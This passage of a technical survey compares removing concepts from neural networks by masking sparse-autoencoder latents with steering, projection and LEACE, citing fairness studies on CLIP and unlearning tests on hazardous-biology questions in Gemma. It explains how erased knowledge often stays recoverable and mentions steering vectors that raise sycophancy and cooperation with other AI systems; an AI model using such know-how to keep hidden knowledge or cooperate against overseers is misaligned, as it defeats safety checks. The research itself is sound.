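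Because of these problems, latents should be tested in more than one way. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one part of the data and checks the ranking on another. It then removes the latents and compares the effect with that of removing control latents that fire about as often. A latent counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds that of the controls and is specific to the concept. Farrell and colleagues made a rougher comparison by clamping randomly chosen latents that were active on one biology question. Some had no effect, and others suppressed the answer but caused much more damage elsewhere than the biology latents did.

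### How many latents to mask

The number of latents masked varies widely between papers. Bărbălau and colleagues always use 16. Karvonen and colleagues use up to 50. They increased the number until different SAEs gave clearly different results, which suits a comparison of SAEs but gives little indication of how many latents must be masked to remove a concept. They call the best number an open problem and found that larger models required more. Farrell and colleagues compared 10, 20 and 50. Masking 10 harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text least, but no number was clearly best for accuracy on unrelated questions. Cywiński and Deja select only 1.9 latents per object on average.

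One reason for the spread is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several latents. The number of latents depends on the SAE and the concept, so no fixed number fits all cases. Selecting only the top-scoring latents can also miss some of those that share the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer the model about equally well, and suggests adding such split latents to the usual selection.

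A percentile cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the number of latents it selects depends on the size of the SAE. When Baker applied the cutoffs from SAeUron's code to an SAE with 5,120 latents, each cutoff selected exactly one latent.

Baker's own method, ESSI, chooses the number automatically:

1. It generates images of the concept and uses a segmentation model to mark the patches that show it.
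2. It ranks the latents by Cywiński and Deja's score, computed only on the marked regions, so that the background does not count.
3. It trains probes to tell marked patches from unmarked ones in the same images, using only the top k latents.
4. It searches for the smallest k, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95 per cent of the accuracy of a probe that uses every latent.

Another probe then sets the removal strength, as described earlier. The search generates no new images, so choosing the latents takes about 9,000 times less computation than in SAeUron, which tests combinations of latents and strengths on generated images. If the strength is chosen by scoring images instead, the search takes only about eight times less computation than SAeUron's.

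Even then, SAeUron's latents removed the object from more images in Baker's tests, 93.7 per cent against 82.7 per cent for ESSI. The gap was especially large for pictures of people. ESSI reached 51 per cent and SAeUron 87 per cent on a combined score for removing the object and keeping the others. An unedited model gets about 50 per cent on this score.

ESSI's stopping rule may be part of the reason. The search stops once it has enough latents to detect the concept, but removing the concept can require masking more. For example, if two latents carry the same information, a probe needs only one, so the search stops after finding it and the other stays in the activation.

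### Assigning latents during training

Another approach is to decide in advance where a concept will go. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, start from an ordinary SAE and assign each concept to the latent with the highest SAeUron score. They then continue training with labels taken from the image prompts. For every concept present in an example, the loss gains a term

−log σ(vᵢ)

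where vᵢ is the assigned latent's value before TopK and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The term is small when the latent responds strongly. Two further terms keep the code sparse and discourage object latents from firing together with style latents.

For "flowers", the top latent's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. With one latent per concept, only the strength needs tuning, which reduces the search from 210 trials to 7. The method removed the object from 94.7 per cent of images, compared with 87.2 per cent for SAeUron.

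The added loss rewards a latent for firing on its own concept but does not specifically penalize it for firing on a similar one. Cassano and colleagues report that related concepts in the same group still interfere with each other. They trained latents for 70 concepts this way. To mask a new concept, the user must retrain the SAE or go back to ranking latents by score.

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) reserves a direction for the concept while training the network itself. The test case is a tiny autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five numbers. A loss term, 1 − z · v, pulls the encoding z of each example labelled "red" towards a fixed direction v. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

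Permanently zeroing the weights of the reserved dimension, the closest equivalent to masking, raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.33, about what a random colour would give. It also raised the error for cyan by 0.34, because nothing had kept other colours out of that dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski then added terms that push all examples away from the dimension, with the term pulling red towards it taking over later in training. After this change, zeroing the weights left the model unable to reconstruct red but did not affect cyan. The experiment has a single, clearly defined concept and almost no competition for space, so it does not show that the method would work in a language model.

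## How does masking differ from editing the residual stream directly?

A direct edit changes an activation without using an SAE. The researcher finds a direction for the concept, usually from labelled examples, and either shifts every activation along it or removes each activation's component along it. Masking a latent in the subtraction form also moves the activation along one direction, the latent's decoder direction. The methods differ in the direction they use and how far they move each activation.

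### Steering, projection and LEACE

Steering adds a fixed vector v to every activation, scaled by a strength α:

s = x + αv

To suppress a concept, the researcher makes α negative. A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as v.

Projection removes the activation's whole component along v:

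s = x − (v · x / v · v) v

After the direction v is projected out of the activations, a probe with weights v outputs zero on every input. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first used projection to remove attributes such as race from word vectors. Later tests could still recover the attribute, so researchers developed more careful ways of finding what to remove. For example, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats the search as a game between a projection that hides the concept and a linear classifier that tries to recover it.

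*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a formula:

s = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales them to vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept's label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

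s = x − [u · (x − μ) / u · δ] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE measures the concept along u but removes it along δ, much as a latent has one direction for detecting a concept and another for writing it. Ordinary projection uses v for both.

The table shows each edit applied to the two activations from the worked example, which differ only by 1.5 units of the unwanted concept. Steering and projection both use v = d₁, and steering uses α = −1.5. The LEACE row is for the case where half of all inputs contain the concept and everything else varies independently of it. In that case, δ points along d₁ and u points along (1, −0.75, 0), the better detector from the earlier example.

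| Edit | Activation with the concept | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| Masking, subtraction form | (1.5, 2, 0.5) | (1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| Steering | (1.5, 2, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) |
| Projection | (0, 2, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) |
| LEACE | (2.25, 2, 0.5) | (2.25, 2, 0.5) |

Steering does not remove any information, because it shifts both activations by the same amount. They stay 1.5 units apart, so a probe with an adjusted threshold works as well as before. Steering can still change what the model does, because later layers receive a weaker signal.

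Projection makes the two activations identical but also removes part of the other concept. Masking left 1.5 units along d₁, all of which come from the other concept, because its direction d₂ overlaps with d₁. Projection deletes those units, so the reading along d₂ falls from 2.5 to 1.6. LEACE avoids this damage in this example by setting the unwanted concept to its average, 0.75 units, on every input and leaving the other concept unchanged.

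### What a probe can still read

The share of d₁ that masking spares becomes a problem when the two concepts tend to occur together. Suppose that the other concept is on average one unit stronger on inputs that contain the unwanted one, as long hair might be in pictures of women. Before any edit, the average gap between the two groups is 1.5d₁ + d₂ = (2.1, 0.8, 0). The edits leave different parts of this gap:

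- Perfect masking removes 1.5d₁ and leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- Projection along d₁ leaves (0, 0.8, 0).
- LEACE leaves no gap, because it also removes some of the other concept.

After perfect masking, even a probe that reads only d₁ can do better than chance, because the groups still differ by 0.6 along d₁. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. An image search that should ignore gender but still find long hair needs to keep the hair concept, but if the purpose is to hide gender from a third party, the remaining information about hair could reveal it.

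A compromise is to remove the unwanted direction while holding the readings of other concepts fixed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes such an edit and compares it with LEACE and with a method that rewrites an embedding as a sparse sum of known concept vectors. In the worked example, the reading along d₂ is 3.4 with the unwanted concept and 2.5 without it. Keeping these readings while setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 4.25, 0.5) and (0, 3.125, 0.5). The two activations are still distinguishable because the unwanted concept contributed 0.9 of the 3.4, and holding an overlapping concept's reading fixed preserves whatever the unwanted concept added to it.

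### When the edit acts

The subtraction form of masking leaves an activation unchanged when the chosen latents are inactive. Projection changes every activation that has a component along v, even if that component comes from another concept. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, and LEACE adds some of the concept to inputs that lack it (0.75 units in the example). Masking therefore changes activations less than these other edits do on text or images unrelated to the concept.

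Masking can miss a concept because it relies on the encoder to detect it. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and an activation contains 0.8 units of the concept, the latent does not fire and masking leaves all 0.8 units in place, whereas projection would remove them.

Steering, projection and LEACE are also affine, which means each is a linear map plus a fixed shift. The edit can therefore be built into the weights and bias of any linear layer that reads the edited activation. If the layer multiplies its input by A and the edit multiplies the activation by Q, the researcher can replace A with AQ, adjust the bias and delete the hook. This doesn't work for masking, which is non-linear because of the encoder's threshold, so the hook has to run the encoder on every activation.

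An edit that responds to the concept can itself reveal the concept. *Oracle LEACE*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a variant of LEACE that uses each input's true label when editing it. It warns that this variant can give a non-linear reader more information about the concept, even though it removes what a linear reader can use. Masking does not use the label, but it depends on whether a latent fires, which is usually a good guide to the label. Clamping the latent to a strongly negative value relies on this link most heavily.

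### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE makes the average activation the same for inputs with and without the concept. This is equivalent to linear guardedness, the paper's term for when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss function.

If two groups have the same average activation and the loss is convex, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the average score is also the same in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing each score in a group with the group's average never increases the expected loss. After this replacement, every activation has the same score, which is equivalent to a constant guess.

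No other affine edit with this property changes the activations less, measured by average squared distance. Masking has no comparable guarantee. If latent 1 has the poorer encoder direction (0.5, 0, 0), it fires at 1.5 on the activation with the concept and at 0.75 on the one without it. Masking then gives (1.5, 2, 0.5) and (0.75, 2, 0.5). This halves the gap between the two activations, but a newly trained probe can still use the remaining difference.

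The LEACE guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose that, along some direction, one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has only 0. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly.

Real activations contain plenty of such information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three sets of text embeddings, then trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small non-linear network, to recover the erased attribute.

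| Embeddings | Erased attribute | MLP accuracy before | After LEACE | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Gender | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Online biographies | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Tweets | Race, inferred from dialect | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The paper's own method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. Its strongest version applies a LEACE-based projection first. On the biographies, this version reduced the MLP's accuracy to 55.9 per cent, close to chance, but kept only 150 of 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent, while LEACE alone left it at 79.8. Removing the information a non-linear classifier can use therefore harmed occupation prediction far more than removing what a linear one can use.

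The guarantee also holds exactly only on the data used to compute the means and covariances. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* with four image models on CelebA. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new images, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, and MLPs scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

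Groups with equal averages over the whole population can still differ within subgroups. He et al. prove that when the concept is associated with a task, LEACE must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among inputs with the same task label. They studied chest X-rays in which a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, often accompanies a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube concept reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

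Their alternative equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It kept the AUC for collapsed lungs at 0.865 and left about the same leakage, 0.767. LEACE lowered the AUC in this case mostly because it hid the tube's association with the diagnosis, which anyone who knows the diagnosis can use anyway.

Even when an edit is guaranteed to remove a concept's linear signal at one layer in the middle of a network, the signal may return by the next. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the residual stream. A linear probe explained 90 per cent of the variance in this measure before the edit and none after it. Immediately after the next attention step, a new probe explained 91 per cent, almost exactly as much as in the unedited model. The edit had removed the linear signal but left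 the information from which the model could rebuild it, a problem that masking at a single layer shares.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds that a visual cue hidden from linear probes can still affect an image classifier's decisions if its effects are spread over other units or already part of later computations.

These limits matter less when the application is linear. Fan and colleagues use LEACE to stop a text's language or source from dominating document search, which compares embeddings by their dot products. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 18 to 83 per cent. Performance on unrelated benchmarks did not fall. But they note that the edit can change the geometry of the remaining content when that content is correlated with what they erase.

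### Data and training

Steering and projection need only a direction, and a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to estimate it. LEACE also needs labelled examples, plus an estimate of the covariance matrix. For activations with 768 entries, that matrix has about 295,000 distinct numbers, so an estimate from a small sample is rough. He and colleagues had only about 100 X-rays that showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and they warn that their separate edit for this group holds only approximately on new images. Once fitted, LEACE needs no labels for the inputs it edits.

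Masking requires training an SAE, which takes far more compute than fitting a direct edit such as LEACE but doesn't need labelled data. Bărbălau and colleagues trained theirs on about 37 million images. The same SAE can be used for many concepts, whereas LEACE has to be fitted again for each one. The researcher still has to select latents for each concept, and most selection methods need labels.

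Masking also depends on chance, because SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different latents. LEACE is a formula, so the same data always give the same edit. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) found this variation between SAEs in a model that classifies particle jets, and also found that ablating single latents had little effect. The study therefore tests whole physical concepts, both by ablating groups of latents and by applying LEACE. A LEACE edit counts as complete only if a new probe on held-out data scores at most 2 percentage points above chance, or explains at most 2 per cent of the variance for a continuous quantity, a check that would also suit masking.

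### Encoder or decoder directions?

A researcher can also use an SAE to find a direction and then edit the activation directly. They have to choose whether to project out the encoder direction or the decoder direction.

The toy case of "female" and "long hair" showed that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the one that represents it. The forum post *stefanhex's shortform* makes the same distinction for edits without an SAE. Logistic regression finds a detecting direction, while the difference in means recovers the representing direction when the features are uncorrelated.

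In the worked example, projecting out the decoder direction d₁ maps both activations to (0, 2, 0.5). Projecting out the encoder direction (1, −0.75, 0) instead maps the activation without the concept to (1.5, 2, 0.5) and the activation with it to (2.04, 2.72, 0.5). Both now have zero component along the encoder direction, as intended, but they still differ by (0.54, 0.72, 0). This difference is 0.9 units of d₂, so the edit has converted the unwanted concept into extra strength of the other one. The example therefore supports using the decoder direction for removal, or better, detecting with one direction and removing along the other, as masking and LEACE do.

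### The Select-and-Project study

Bărbălau and colleagues found the opposite in a real model. They removed gender from the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16, using a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents. Their method, Select-and-Project, works as follows:

1. It selects the 16 latents most closely tied to gender.
2. It trains a logistic regression to predict gender from these latents' values before thresholding, which gives each latent a weight wᵢ.
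3. It combines their encoder directions into one axis, v = Σ wᵢeᵢ.
4. It projects v out of every embedding.

Bărbălau and colleagues call the weighted combination "interpolation". They also tested projection without interpolation, using the selected encoder or decoder directions unchanged, and compared both versions with the subtraction form of masking.

The tests used CelebA and FairFace. For each search, they measured the KL divergence between the gender shares in the top 500 images and in the dataset, which is zero when the shares match. The CelebA tests also included hair colour classification, measured by the AUC for the worst-performing group. The table gives the KL divergence followed by the worst-group AUC for each way of selecting latents. The unedited embeddings had a KL divergence of 0.114 and a worst-group AUC of 0.755.

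| Removal on CelebA | Linear probe | Stylist | CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.260 / 0.521 | 0.061 / 0.528 | 0.101 / 0.748 |
| Projection, decoder directions | 0.083 / 0.655 | 0.067 / 0.652 | 0.096 / 0.750 |
| Projection, encoder directions | 0.056 / 0.632 | 0.035 / 0.629 | 0.165 / 0.744 |
| Interpolated projection, decoder | 0.103 / 0.753 | 0.099 / 0.752 | 0.130 / 0.756 |
| Interpolated projection, encoder | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.079 / 0.752 | 0.123 / 0.753 |

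According to the abstract, the method improves fairness by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional SAE use. This figure comes from comparing the interpolated encoder projection, which scored 0.079, with masking of probe-selected latents, which scored 0.260. The masking baseline is unusually weak. It made the search results more than twice as skewed as leaving the embeddings alone, and its score varied widely, with a reported spread of ±0.154.

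The two methods also select their latents differently. When Stylist chooses the latents for both, masking is fairer, at 0.061 against 0.079. But masking reduces the hair-colour classifier's worst-group AUC to 0.528, barely better than chance, while the interpolated projection hardly reduces it. Select-and-Project's advantage therefore lies in preserving other information rather than in removing more gender information.

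Projecting out the encoder directions without interpolation gives the fairest result in the table, 0.035, but an AUC of only 0.629. No version combines the best fairness with intact accuracy.

The comparison also depends on the fairness measure. The study reports MaxSkew as well, which measures how over-represented the most favoured gender is in the results. Masking latents chosen by CLIP scores reduced MaxSkew from 0.294 to 0.237, close to the best result of 0.235, with almost no loss of AUC, but it had little effect on KL divergence. With Stylist, masking and interpolated encoder projection had nearly the same MaxSkew, at 0.263 and 0.261.

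Encoder directions also outperform decoder directions less consistently than the main comparison suggests. Without interpolation, decoder directions left the KL divergence 1.9 times as high as encoder directions did for latents chosen by Stylist, and 1.5 times as high for those chosen by the probe. With interpolation, the advantage of encoder directions was small for Stylist and absent for the probe. For latents chosen by CLIP scores without interpolation, encoder directions made the results more skewed than no edit.

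On FairFace, where the searches used stereotyped queries such as "burglar", the unedited embeddings had a KL divergence of 0.130. With probe-selected latents, projection reduced this to 0.042 using encoder directions and 0.105 using decoder directions. Masking reduced it to 0.057, which is better than the decoder projection but worse than the encoder projection. Projection using encoder directions gave 0.048 with latents selected by Stylist, but raised the divergence to 0.346 with latents selected by CLIP scores. In the comparison with other published methods, the divergence was 0.048 ± 0.006 for Select-and-Project and 0.057 ± 0.015 for masking, so the ranges overlap. FairFace has labels only for race, gender and age, so it has no separate task for measuring how much other information is lost.

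Bărbălau and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mixed "human + male" and "human + female" latents described earlier. Interpolation gives the two genders' latents weights of opposite sign, so the shared human part cancels. This explanation fits the recovery in AUC, but they present it as intuition and did not test it by examining the latents. It also does not explain why masking hurt the hair-colour classifier more than projecting out the decoder directions of the same latents (0.528 against 0.652). From the worked example, one would expect the reverse, since masking leaves more of the activation in place. One possible reason is that masking subtracts a different amount from each image's activation, and the uneven remainder makes classification harder.

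A direct edit without the SAE did worse on fairness. Bărbălau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings and used its weights as the direction to remove. The AUC stayed at 0.754, but the KL divergence rose from 0.114 without editing to 0.146. They argue that such a classifier can exploit spurious cues for gender, whereas Select-and-Project can only combine the 16 selected encoder directions. This result is the study's clearest evidence that an SAE helps find a better direction, though the study did not include LEACE.

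Methods that edit the text query instead of the images often did better on CelebA. One of them, BendVLM, uses knowledge of the task and reached a divergence of 0.019. Combining it with Select-and-Project reduced this to 0.010, which is the basis for the study's claim of a 1.8-fold improvement on the state of the art.

The study lists three limitations: each new model needs its own SAE, interpolation works only for attributes with two values, and the experiments do not test whether reducing one bias amplifies another.

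### Cleaning a steering vector with an SAE

An SAE can also help compute a better steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual mask by keeping the latents that differ most between examples with and without a concept and setting all the others to zero. They then decode, add the reconstruction error back and compute the steering vector from the resulting activations. Steering the model with this vector doesn't require running the SAE.

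For the difference in means, the effect of cleaning is easy to derive. The decoder bias cancels, which leaves

v = Σ Δzᵢdᵢ + Δerror, summed over the latents kept

where Δ stands for the average with the concept minus the average without it. The original vector has the same form but sums over all latents. Cleaning therefore deletes many small terms, which Zhao and colleagues regard as noise, and keeps any part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

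The vectors were tested on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 questions for each. A second language model judged the answers, and the score was the increase in the share of answers that showed the desired behaviour. The SAE had 131,072 latents, of which between 1,000 and 10,000 were kept.

With 1,000 latents, cleaning improved the difference-in-means vector for five of the six behaviours. For example, the score for sycophancy rose from 16 to 22 per cent, and the score for cooperating with other AI systems rose from 38 to 46 per cent. With 5,000 latents, cleaning improved the vector for only three behaviours. When the vectors came from a linear probe, cleaning with 1,000 latents helped for one of the six behaviours, and the score for cooperating with other AI systems fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

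These differences are small, since one answer out of 50 is two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also compare the best of four settings with a single baseline, which favours the cleaned vectors. When they added the discarded latents back at increasing strength, success generally fell, which supports the idea that those latents interfere with steering. All the experiments add a behaviour. They did not test removing a concept by subtracting or projecting out a cleaned vector, which would be a natural next step.

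## How much of the concept is left after masking?

In an early test on a language model's knowledge, zeroing the relevant latent had no measurable effect. Later studies removed more of the concept, but mostly by clamping latents to strongly negative values or training a different kind of SAE.

### Biology knowledge in two small models

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model can get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. To filter out lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues asked each question with the options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time. This left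 172 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B.

Some guesses still pass this filter. When the prompt left out the question, Gemma 2B still chose the right option under all 24 orderings for 39 of its 172 questions. One clue is length, since the longest option is correct for 42 per cent of the benchmark's questions.

When a layer 9 latent in Gemma 2B for natural selection and adaptation was clamped to zero, the model still gave the correct option on one related question a probability above 0.99. That probability changed little down to a clamp value of −5 and started to fall between −10 and −15. At about −18 to −20, the model gave one of the wrong options a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until the latent was clamped below −30.

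Clamping to −20 is a much larger edit than zeroing, and it made the model certain of a wrong answer. This doesn't look like missing knowledge, because a model that had simply lost the answer should spread its probability over the four options. The clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10 to 50 latents together in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which suppressed many more answers. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights so that activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction and those on ordinary text stay close to their original values. Both methods left the model with similar accuracy on the biology questions. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions, but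 less to its prediction of ordinary text. RMU doesn't cleanly delete knowledge either. After RMU, Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent.

The random-direction control tests whether it matters which latent is clamped. Whenever a biology latent fired, the hook clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. In Gemma 2B, this suppressed the answers as effectively as clamping the biology latents had. In Gemma 2 2B, it suppressed far fewer answers and damaged ordinary text more, so the suppression there depended at least partly on the biology latents' own directions. The two experiments also used different layers, SAEs and methods of selecting latents, and any of these could explain the different results.

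### A different result with Harry Potter

Zeroing looked much more effective in an informal test on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Each edit zeroed a single latent related to Harry Potter in layer 3, 20 or 25 (the last layer). The model then continued short passages that hinted at the books, and GPT-4 rated how much familiarity with them each continuation showed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeroing the latent in layer 25 lowered the average rating from 0.177 to 0.012.

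The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference from the biology result. Familiarity fell by about 95 per cent at all three layers, including layer 3, where Farrell and colleagues edited the chat version of the same model.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. The familiarity score counts names and details that the model produces without being given them. The latents in layers 20 and 25 promote words such as "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort", so zeroing these latents makes the model less likely to write those words, even if it still contains information about the story. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to pick the right answer from the options given.

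Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found the same gap between open-ended and multiple-choice questions when they tested several erasure methods. One of these, PISCES, uses SAE latents to edit the model's weights. On eight concepts in Gemma 2 2B, it reduced accuracy on open-ended questions from 62.0 to 6.5 per cent, which alone would suggest that the knowledge was nearly gone. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 74.2 to 60.5 per cent.

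The Harry Potter edit also raised the model's loss on general web text, which rarely mentions Harry Potter, from 2.44 to between 2.77 and 2.93. This suggests that the hook used the replacement form. Without a control run on the unmasked code, it is unclear how much of the lost familiarity came from the mask and how much from generally poorer writing.

### Concepts that span several latents

Masking one latent leaves much of a concept in place if the SAE has split the concept among several. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, suppressing a single latent removes nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active latents for "church" leaves churches in the images. The paper suggests that splitting is more likely when a concept has varied visual elements or few training examples.

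Cassano and colleagues saw a similar pattern for buildings and rabbits. In an ordinary SAE, the highest-scoring latent covered only parts of the object, and which parts it covered changed between denoising steps. After their supervised training, a simple classifier recognised the objects about as well from the single assigned latent as from all the latents.

Splitting is easy to handle once someone has found all the parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a lowercase "l". A probe that uses both latents recognises the letter much better than a probe that uses only one, so both belong in the mask.

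### Absorption

Absorption is harder to detect because the general latent seems to cover the whole concept. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

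Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction, so the "short" latent had contained the information about the letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" points along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE can represent it in two ways:

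- Two latents fire, one for each concept, both with the value 1. The L1 penalty is 2.
- One latent fires, with the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) and the value 1.41. The L1 penalty is 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the second because it uses fewer latents. When a specific concept always occurs with a general one, the SAE can therefore merge the general direction into the specific one.

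Masking the "starts with S" latent removes the letter from the activations of other words, but leaves the activation for "short" at (1, 1). Masking the "short" latent too gives (0, 0), which deletes the rest of the word's meaning. Projecting out the letter's direction, (1, 0), would give the right answer, (0, 1). A biology latent could fail in the same way on an organism that has its own latent, and a person reviewing the biology latent's strongest examples would have no reason to suspect the failure.

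Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, several hundred including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU versions. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general latent does not fire and a single other latent clearly dominates. The SAE's sparsity also affects what a mask misses. With a low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones, while with a high L0 they missed few right tokens but often fired on wrong ones.

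### What later layers put back

Even if the mask covers the right latents, any part of the concept in the SAE's reconstruction error remains, unless the hook replaces the activations with the masked reconstruction and so discards the error. Later layers can also restore what the mask removed.

Attention can bring the concept back by copying it from other tokens. This probably happened in the astronomy model, where a property erased with LEACE was readable again after one attention step. Absorption is therefore a bigger problem, because if it causes the mask to miss the concept at one token, attention can copy the concept from there to the tokens where the mask worked.

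The other way is self-repair, in which later parts of the network offset the loss of an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) switched off attention layers in a language model and measured the model's score for its predicted token. Self-repair was strongest after the loss of a middle layer, when changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later parts do not switch on in response to damage. They already oppose the signal in the unedited model, and removing the signal removes the opposition too. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (unedited) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement).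 They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict, and the results fitted a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. If a = 0 and γ = −1, it contributes −1 in the unedited model and 0 once the signal is gone, so the verdict falls by 1 less than the amount the neurons had supplied. Of 81 later units, 68 clearly followed the law, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion depends partly on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units.

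Their framework also shows that zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's value is v after the edit, the strength of the signal is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the opposite's value minus the statement's own. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives λ = −3 on a true statement, far past the value for a false one. On a false statement, it gives λ = 3, which strengthens the original signal.

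SAE latents often avoid this problem. If a latent's activation is 4 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, zeroing the latent gives exactly the value it has without the concept. Latents that are active on most inputs still have the problem. Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons, attention heads and directions derived from the weights, not SAE latents, but a counterweight that reads the residual stream should respond to a masked latent the same way. A test of the model's output can therefore underestimate how much of the concept a mask removed at the layer where it was applied.

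Farrell and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether their latent carried only a small part of the knowledge, other latents carried the rest, or later layers made up for the loss.

### Detecting first, then pushing hard

Two methods from 2025 bring the model much closer to chance on the biology questions. Both use the chosen latents mainly to detect the topic, then add a large vector to the activation, so they do more than plain masking.

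*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tests two rules in layer 7 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime sets a biology latent to −300 if it exceeds a small positive threshold. Refusal Clamp sets a different latent, associated with refusing requests, to −500 if any of ten biology latents exceeds the threshold.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduce Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which makes one decision for the whole text:

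1. It compares each latent's average squared value on hazardous and ordinary text, keeps the latents with the highest ratios and selects those with the highest values on hazardous text.
2. It computes the share of tokens in a new text on which at least one selected latent fires.
3. If this share exceeds a threshold, it clamps all the selected latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing.

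For the biology test, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the shares in a sample of ordinary texts, so about 5 per cent of those texts would trigger the clamp.

The table shows both studies' results. The last column is accuracy on selected subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Muhamed and colleagues count only questions that the unedited model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the answer choices, so its accuracy before masking is 100 per cent.

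| Questions | Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| All | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| All | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| All | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Always correct before | No edit | 100% | 100% |
| Always correct before | Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
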